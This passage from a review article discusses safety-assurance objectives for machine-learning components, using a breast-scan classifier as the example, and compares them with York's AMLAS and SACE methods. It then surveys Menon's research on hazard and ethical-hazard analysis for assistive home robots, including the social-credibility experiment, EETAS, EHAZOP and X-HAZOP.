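**Unfamiliar inputs (ARC1-2).** The hospital also needs to know whether the network can handle a particular scan. The simplest check is to store the lowest and highest value of every feature in the development data and accept any scan within those ranges, but this can miss unfamiliar combinations of values. For example, if the development data contain large tumours only in older patients and small ones only in younger patients, a large tumour in a young patient passes the check even though the data include no such case.

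The supplier could instead measure the distance to the nearest known example, but any threshold would be hard to justify because a small difference in one feature may matter more than a large difference in another. The supplier could also train several networks from different starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, though this takes more computing power.

The group's general options for how the system should then respond include reusing the last good input, substituting the closest familiar one, and declaring the result invalid. Reusing the last input may be reasonable for a vehicle's sensor, but in a hospital it would mean judging one patient by another patient's scan, so the classifier should declare the result invalid and send the scan to a radiologist.

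**Wrong outputs (ARC1-5).** The group expects even the best learned component to make errors orders of magnitude more often than conventional safety-critical software. It describes three designs that could tolerate them:

- A conventionally written checker examines each output, and the system runs the model again if the output looks wrong. This is a poor fit for the classifier. Nobody can write simple rules that recognise a missed cancer, and a network with no random element gives the same answer to the same scan every time.
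- Several models work in parallel and vote. If three networks each miss 5% of cancers independently, a majority vote misses only about 0.7%. If they learned from the same scans and miss the same cancers, it still misses 5%. The group itself doubts that developers can always make the models different enough.
- A safety switch chooses between the model and a simpler channel that is always safe but performs less well. Much of the burden of proof then falls on the switch and the simple channel, which engineers know how to assure. For the classifier, the safe channel could be referral to a radiologist, but the switch would still have to recognise when to use it.

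**Adaptation (ARC3-2).** The supplier retrains the network on images from the new scanner and sends the hospital an update. The group wants the system to behave appropriately before, during and after such a change. The hospital could run two copies, so that one keeps reading scans while the other updates. An integrity check should detect a failed update, and the system can then go back to the previous version. Going back is less attractive if the update was meant to correct a serious flaw, so the system also needs a safe state it can stay in for a long time.

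A related objective (ARC3-1) covers the content of the update. The supplier could set a minimum level of performance for each of a defined set of situations, and release an update only if it meets them all. This test is more definite than the check for learned behaviour in Menon and Alexander's claim E1, which set no limit on drift. But an update can improve detection of common tumours while making a rare one harder to detect. For that trade-off, the group can only suggest an evidence-based argument that the balance is right.

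**Monitoring in use (PLT1-6).** Once the system is in service, the hospital and supplier look for new hazards, including cyber threats, and for signs that people are using it outside its intended setting. They probably cannot analyse every scan, so they must justify their choice of sample. A random sample shows ordinary performance, while one weighted towards unusual patients is more likely to reveal gaps in the training data.

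Elsewhere the group observes that an autonomous system may be involved in an accident without anyone noticing. This is a serious problem for the classifier because a missed cancer may come to light only months later. The hospital would have to keep enough information to reconstruct what the network did, and compare old outputs with later diagnoses.

### How much evidence is enough

The group uses tailoring to determine how much evidence is sufficient. Developers assign a separate criticality level, comparable to the integrity levels in older software standards, to each computation, architecture and platform. They must justify each level and how the levels relate. A low-criticality computation can be part of a high-criticality platform, for example if a reliable subsystem monitors its results.

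The Safety Critical Systems Club guidance keeps all 44 objectives at every level and varies the effort and the amount of evidence, whereas some standards let developers drop certain requirements at lower levels. Its illustration for the computation level has two grades, "Basic" and "Very High". The group is less confident in the details of this illustration than in the objectives.

| Subject | Basic | Added at Very High |
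|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | A data summary that reveals shifts across many inputs | Detection from single inputs; tests of the detection method |
| Test coverage | Tests that suitably cover the inputs expected in use | Coverage of failures, attacks and the model's internal features; formal (mathematical) methods |
| Explanation | A documented approach; explanations of single results | Explanations of behaviour on groups of inputs, adapted to different readers |
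| Data storage | Protection against accidental changes | Protection against unauthorised changes |

For many objectives, the group considers the field too immature for a simple scale. In those cases, developers should record any unused techniques that could plausibly have increased confidence, and explain why they did not use them. If the breast-scan supplier tested only the expected inputs, it would have to justify not examining the network's internal features, and for a highly critical system the justification would have to be very strong.

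This is useful because a reviewer can more easily challenge a stated omission than notice an unstated one. However, developers still have no clear point at which to stop, because the list of plausible techniques grows with each year of research and the group does not define what makes a justification strong enough. Words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" are deliberately open, and developers have to justify their own interpretation.

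Menon's earlier work with York could have helped here, because the 2010 guidance gave suppliers a way to weigh assurance deficits. The SASWG treated managing these deficits as out of scope, reasoning that it should happen naturally as developers work through the objectives. That seems optimistic, because a supplier can address every objective and still have no method for deciding whether 30 scans of a rare tumour are enough.

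### AMLAS and the connection with York

The closest comparison is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method that York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme released in 2021. AMLAS takes developers through six stages and provides an argument pattern for each. The Safety Critical Systems Club document includes the group's own mapping between its guidance and AMLAS.

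| AMLAS stage | What it could involve for the classifier | Where the group found a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | State the network's role, where hospitals will use it and what its safety case covers | Safe platform behaviour, faults and misuse, the environment, and what the system needs from the model |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn the hospital's safety requirement into a minimum detection rate, and validate it | Mostly the same objectives, plus tolerance of wrong outputs and the choice of algorithm |
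| 3. Data management | Specify which scans are needed, collect them and check that they are sufficient | Data acquisition, pre-processing, required behaviour and distribution shift |
| 4. Model learning | Train the network and test it on scans held back from training | Choice of algorithm, requirements, performance measures and test coverage |
| 5. Model verification | Show that it meets its requirements on scans absent from development | The same objectives as for learning, plus distribution shift |
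| 6. Model deployment | Connect it to the scanner and records, and show that the whole system remains safe | Failed inputs, wrong outputs, platform verification and monitoring |

The group concluded that its objectives suitably cover the topics in AMLAS. It described the comparison as top-level and left out the argument patterns because it does not prescribe the form of an argument. That is a large omission for anyone writing a safety case, since under AMLAS the supplier produces an explicit argument at every stage, with its assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties. The SASWG objectives help the supplier find evidence, but the supplier must construct the argument that connects it.

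AMLAS is also stricter about data. Developers write data requirements first and then judge the data against them, whereas the SASWG objectives do not focus specifically on data requirements. The SASWG objectives cover more types of learning, including reinforcement learning and models that continue to learn in use, while AMLAS concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. A supplier could reasonably use AMLAS for the network's safety case and the SASWG objectives to check for omissions in the surrounding system.

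Menon did not write AMLAS, but its first author, Hawkins, co-wrote the 2009 defence guidance with her when she was at York. She was at Hertfordshire by 2018, when she and Alexander published their paper on ethics and autonomous systems. The SASWG is another connection, since Hawkins, Alexander and two others from York contributed to the group's 2022 edition.

York followed AMLAS with Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), which covers the whole system and its surroundings. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) calls SACE the first methodology with a detailed process for creating a safety case for an autonomous system. SACE recommends that readers be aware of the SASWG's objectives as complementary guidance. Version 1.1, from 2026, keeps this recommendation and still cites the third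 edition of the objectives, although the fourth came out in 2024.

### Limits and later arguments

In 2022 the group acknowledged that its objectives were better grounded in theory than in practice. Several projects had applied them, but the group did not yet consider them "proven through use". It was often unclear how best to satisfy an objective or how to show that a developer had done so. The group also admitted that it gave little information on integrating software with hardware, and that the relationship between adaptation and continued learning in use remained "somewhat opaque".

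The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024) contains the comparisons that the group removed from the main document. The group explained there that the main document no longer needed them because confidence in the content "has been established". The comparisons are good evidence that the list has no large gaps in its topics, but they cannot show that developers who follow it build safer systems, or that two reviewers would agree on whether a supplier had met an objective. Published results from projects would be more persuasive.

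The group also leaves ethics out of scope, except to suggest that developers may need to check an algorithm for bias. Suppose the classifier detects 95% of cancers in most patients but only 80% in women with dense breast tissue. The objectives on performance and coverage should lead the supplier to discover this difference. Menon and Alexander designed their ethics assurance case to answer questions such as whether the hospital may accept it.

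In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York try to bring these questions into one safety case. They propose a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument, in which developers consider safety alongside other ethical concerns, combine technical evidence with evidence about people and organisations, and keep to established practice, such as making their effort proportionate to the risk. The proposal covers both narrow systems like the classifier and general-purpose models. General-purpose models are harder to fit into the SASWG's 2022 objectives, because much of the suggested evidence depends on a definite task. A supplier can list the scanners and age bands that matter for breast scans, but can't draw up a comparable list for a model that people may ask to do almost anything.

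## Hazard analysis for assistive robots, 2019–2026

Developers who follow the SASWG's objectives still need to know which hazards their evidence should address. Since 2019, much of Menon's research at Hertfordshire has been on how to identify the hazards of assistive robots, which help people at home with tasks such as taking medication or exercising. Much of this help is spoken. A reminder protects the user only if they act on it, and it can cause harm even when the robot delivers it as designed.

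### Warnings that people ignore

In their 2019 position paper *Does A Loss of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, Menon and Holthaus argued that a robot that loses "social credibility", their term for its social effectiveness, may also get worse at its safety functions. For example, a robot that notices an oven left on may be unable to switch it off, so it has to get a person to do it.

The same year, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian tested the idea on 30 people (*How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*). They hypothesised that people would be less willing to follow safety alerts from a robot that broke social norms, and less thorough when they did follow them. They had some reason to expect an effect, because drivers in an earlier study had switched off an irritating speed-warning system while accepting that it improved safety.

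The experiment took place in the university's Robot House, a four-bedroom home near the campus. Each participant solved Sudoku puzzles in the living room while a mobile robot, Fetch, inspected the house and came back with four warnings. It warned once that the oven was on, twice that some kitchen power plugs were on, and once that a second robot, Pepper, was overheating in the bedroom. The experimenters had told participants they could decide for themselves whether to do anything.

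For 15 participants, Fetch behaved politely. It kept a suitable distance, approached from the front and said "Excuse me?" before a warning. For the other 15, it passed too close, approached from behind with its head down and said "Hey!" The warnings that followed had the same wording in both groups.

People with the polite robot tended to respond more often, especially to the second warning about the plugs. When they got up, they almost always dealt with the hazard, whereas some people with the rude robot went to look and then left the device on. People with the rude robot also took longer on average to switch off the plugs, but not to switch off Pepper. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers had not expected them to be with so few people. They also wrote that the polite robot tended to do better on every questionnaire item, but in their figures the rude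 one did slightly better on warmth (2.79 against 2.70).

Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the two robots differed in five ways. People may have resented the rudeness, or a voice from behind may have been harder to understand. Holthaus and colleagues suggest that participants may have liked the polite robot more, or trusted its assessment over their own. Menon later advertised a PhD project on the question at the University of Hertfordshire, titled *Social norms and the credibility of interactive robots in safety-critical scenarios*.

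The possibility still matters for any safety case that counts a warning as a safeguard. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robot detects 95% of the occasions when its user leaves the oven on, and the user acts on 80% of the warnings. Together they deal with 76% of the occasions. If the user comes to find the robot annoying and acts on only half the warnings, that falls to 47.5%, even though the detector works as well as before. The supplier therefore needs evidence about users as well as sensors. That evidence should come from months in people's own kitchens, since one visit to a laboratory house provides little evidence of how someone will respond to the hundredth warning. Until the supplier has it, its absence is an assurance deficit in the sense of the 2010 guidance.

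### HAZOP and ethical trade-offs

A robot with control of the oven could avoid the problem by switching the oven off without asking, but it would sometimes overrule a person who was cooking. *EETAS* (Menon, Carta and Foerster, 2022) proposes a process for discussing such conflicts with the public. The process borrows from HAZOP, the technique used in the braking-controller example.

A HAZOP team works from a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late". It pairs each guide word with each function and asks what could cause that deviation, what harm might follow and what would prevent it. For a robot that reminds its user to take medication, "no" might mean that the battery is flat, so no reminder comes and the user misses a dose. "More" might mean a repeated reminder, after which a forgetful user takes two doses. The team passes over combinations that make no sense. The method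 forces people to consider cases they would otherwise miss, but they still have to imagine the consequences.

In EETAS, developers first describe the system in plain language to a group that includes future users, regulators and members of the public. Teams of four to ten people then select the relevant ethical principles from a set of cards, which they can add to. Next they invent scenarios in which two principles conflict. For example, a user who doesn't want to take their medication tells the robot not to mention it today, so obeying the user conflicts with protecting their long-term health. Guide words such as "too much", "inconsistently" and "unequally" help the teams think of more scenarios.

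Finally, the teams swap scenarios and look for constraints under which they would accept different outcomes. They might accept the robot's silence if the user had agreed to that rule in advance, or if the medicine were only a vitamin. Developers who must write a risk profile could use these answers to learn which priorities the public would accept. The scoring is questionable, though, because a team earns points for finding constraints that make at least two balances acceptable and earns nothing for concluding that one outcome is wrong under any conditions.

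The pilot had fewer than 20 participants, 93% of them with a background in design, who worked from a written description of a robot. The researchers carried out the first two steps themselves and left out the guide words for lack of time. After the workshop, participants rated how well they had understood ethical trade-offs before it and how well they understood them now, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings rose from 2.6 to 3.8 among participants without a robotics background and from 3.4 to 4.2 among the others. But people who have just spent an afternoon on a subject are likely to feel that they have learned something. The pilot did not test whether a developer could use the results to build a better robot.

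### EHAZOP

In 2024 Menon and four colleagues introduced EHAZOP, or "ethical HAZOP", which uses guide words to look for ethical hazards. One of the colleagues, Austen Rainer of Queen's University Belfast, describes these hazards on his website Stories and Computing as events, properties or characteristics of a system that could lead to ethical harm. The standard BS 8611 lists many ethical hazards, including deception and robot addiction, but has no procedure for identifying which ones a particular robot presents.

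EHAZOP differs from an ordinary HAZOP mainly in that analysts look for departures from what the user expects, rather than from what the designers intended. A robot can therefore present an ethical hazard even when it works as designed. Expectations vary from person to person, so the results depend heavily on who takes part in the analysis.

As Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025), in *X-HAZOP*, describe it, the process has roughly these steps:

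1. Participants read an accessible description of the robot. In the workshops, they also saw it work and asked questions.
2. They choose one of its functions, an aspect of its physical design, or the amount of autonomy it has.
3. They apply a guide word: more, less, early, late, opposite, different, in addition or never. This produces a "what if?" question about the user's expectations.
4. They discuss whether the situation could cause ethical harm, and to whom.
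5. They record any hazards.

One row of the analysis might look like this. The function, guide word and hazard come from the workshops, but the wording of the question is invented.

| Function | Guide word | Question | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot detects from activity and facial expression that the user is lonely, and offers a video call with a relative | More | What if the robot offers calls more often than the user expects? | Erosion of confidence: the user begins to doubt their own feelings because of the robot's prompts |

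Five university researchers, with backgrounds from architecture to robotics, tried the method first, in a workshop at the Robot House with ARI, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. The second workshop took half a day at a girls' school in Hatfield, where 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 analysed Pepper. Both groups could choose from three functions: the loneliness function, a medication reminder, and a coaching function that suggests stretching after the user has been still for a while.

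The combined results have 16 entries. Most fall under headings already in BS 8611, such as lack of privacy, but three hazards are new. The first is erosion of confidence. The second is "cultural flattening", in which users take the robot's prompts as a sign of how they ought to live and lose touch with their own culture. The third is "lack of associative control". If the robot always offers company as a cure for feeling bad, the user may stop thinking of company as a pleasure.

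Both groups also noticed that some cultures value stillness and silence, which the coaching function treats as something to correct. The pupils noticed this sooner than the researchers, and Menon and colleagues attribute the difference partly to demographics. This is a reasonable guess, though the groups also differed in size, age and robot. The method is meant to include people whom technology has marginalised, particularly through age, frailty or disability, and a school class and five academics are far from representative of them. Neither group had time for all the guide words and functions, so Menon and colleagues' results are, as they call them, only a proof of concept.

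### Stories and creative thinking

Menon and Rainer had been working on stories for some years before this. *Stories and narratives in safety engineering* (Menon and Rainer, 2021) examined the Byzantine Generals Problem, a well-known story about computers that must agree even though some are faulty. In the story, several generals camped outside an enemy city have to agree on a plan by messenger, but some are traitors. When Menon and Rainer gave the story to a group of professional writers, all of them assumed that the generals wanted to capture the city and that, if they failed to agree, they would stay put and starve it out. A safety-critical system has no such fallback, and failing to agree may itself be a disaster.

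The authors mainly concluded that engineers should construct their stories more carefully. They left for future work the use of a reader's confusion to find underspecified parts of a system. The writers' mistake suggests how that might work, because it raises the question of what the system should do when its parts cannot agree. *The Language of Risks and the Risks of Language* (Rainer, Menon and Gibb, 2023) extended the interest in narrative to how word choice can hide or exaggerate a risk.

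Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that creativity is essential to finding ethical hazards. Engineers have established methods for safety hazards and a legal duty to deal with them. They have neither for ethical hazards, so the outcome depends largely on the team. The same function can also affect people differently. A checklist can remind a team that deception is possible, but someone still has to imagine how a lonely widower would react when the robot offers him a call for the fourth time. Menon and Rainer therefore treat guide words as a way to start a discussion and warn against applying them by rote.

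X-HAZOP, a family of methods that Menon and colleagues presented in 2025, adds a stage called CHAZOP ("creative HAZOP") before EHAZOP. In this stage, a team applies guide words to the plot, characters, setting and other elements of a text, asking, for example, what would change if the reader met a character earlier. CHAZOP is meant to produce stories or plain descriptions of the robot that people without technical training can understand, so that more of them can take part in the ethical analysis.

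About ten writers tested CHAZOP on their own fiction in Belfast, and most found it helpful. Nobody used it to improve a description of a robot, and the EHAZOP groups worked on one-sentence functions the researchers supplied. The X-HAZOP paper's abstract therefore goes beyond the evidence in claiming that the techniques improve descriptions of the robot. The authors plan a workshop that combines the two stages.

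### Whether the method finds more hazards

The workshops had no control group, so there is no direct evidence that EHAZOP finds more or better hazards than another method would. The closest thing to a comparison is the check against BS 8611, which produced the three new hazards. These are useful, but a group without guide words might have thought of them too. The number that count as new also depends on how finely the hazards are divided. The authors relate cultural flattening, for example, to an existing entry on respect for cultural diversity.

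The other evidence is that 75% of the pupils who answered the question believed they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. Thirteen pupils took part, so this is at most nine people. The hazards they named were dehumanisation, lack of privacy and cultural flattening. The first two are in BS 8611, so a group with a copy of the standard would already have had them.

Participants also valued teamwork (97%) more than the structured questions (85%), and across the workshops they found the discussion after the guide words most useful. Menon and Rainer take this as support for creativity, but it is equally consistent with most of the benefit coming from a varied group having time to talk. A fair test would give some groups EHAZOP and others only the BS 8611 list, with the same robot and the same amount of time, and have reviewers judge the hazards without knowing which group found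 them.

A longer list of hazards would not necessarily help a developer either, because EHAZOP has no step for judging how likely or serious each hazard is. A company that has listed 16 hazards and can afford to fix four must choose among them by some other means.

### The STRAWMAN project

Between January 2024 and October 2025, Menon also worked on STRAWMAN, a project to scope a safety standard for assistive robots in health and social care. The University of Hertfordshire lists her as principal investigator, but the project's summary, *Scoping an industry safety standard for robots in health and social care*, names Christopher Harper of UWE Bristol in that role and Menon as a team member. She may have led Hertfordshire's part of the work.

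Existing standards cover how manufacturers should build robots and how the robots should operate, but the STRAWMAN team found none on the quality of the care that robots help to provide. *Automating the home*, a report from the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, likewise calls regulation and standards for assistive robots in the home "limited at best". The team consulted regulators, care practitioners, manufacturers and users, and aimed to prepare a draft to submit to standards agencies. No draft appears to have been published, and neither the university nor the team lists one among the project's results.

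### The trained model inside the robot

None of these studies analyses the errors of a trained model. The social credibility experiment used a fixed sequence of warnings, EETAS used a written specification, and the EHAZOP groups considered what the robot does but not how it does it. Rainer's website also recommends EHAZOP for AI without a body, but this too would be an analysis of behaviour in use.

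The loneliness function would almost certainly need a learned component to interpret activity and facial expressions. The University of Hertfordshire lists Menon as a co-author of several papers on recognising human activity in the home, including a 2024 paper on a neural network that uses skeleton data. The X-HAZOP and EETAS papers do not cite this research.

The two kinds of work would complement each other. For example, the robot might assess its user on 1,000 evenings, and the user might be lonely on 50 of them. If the model detects 80% of the lonely evenings and wrongly flags 10% of the others, the robot makes 40 appropriate offers of a call and 95 inappropriate ones. About 70% of its offers, or nearly three a month, then go to someone who was not lonely. An engineer who measures this rate may think the false alarms are harmless. An EHAZOP team can't discover the rate by discussion,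 but it can explain that a user who keeps hearing that they are lonely may come to believe it.

A developer could turn the hazard into a requirement, such as no more than one unwanted offer a month, and test the model against it. Meeting this limit on average would not be enough. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial expression, and if the model misreads the faces of people who have it, they might receive most of the unwanted offers.
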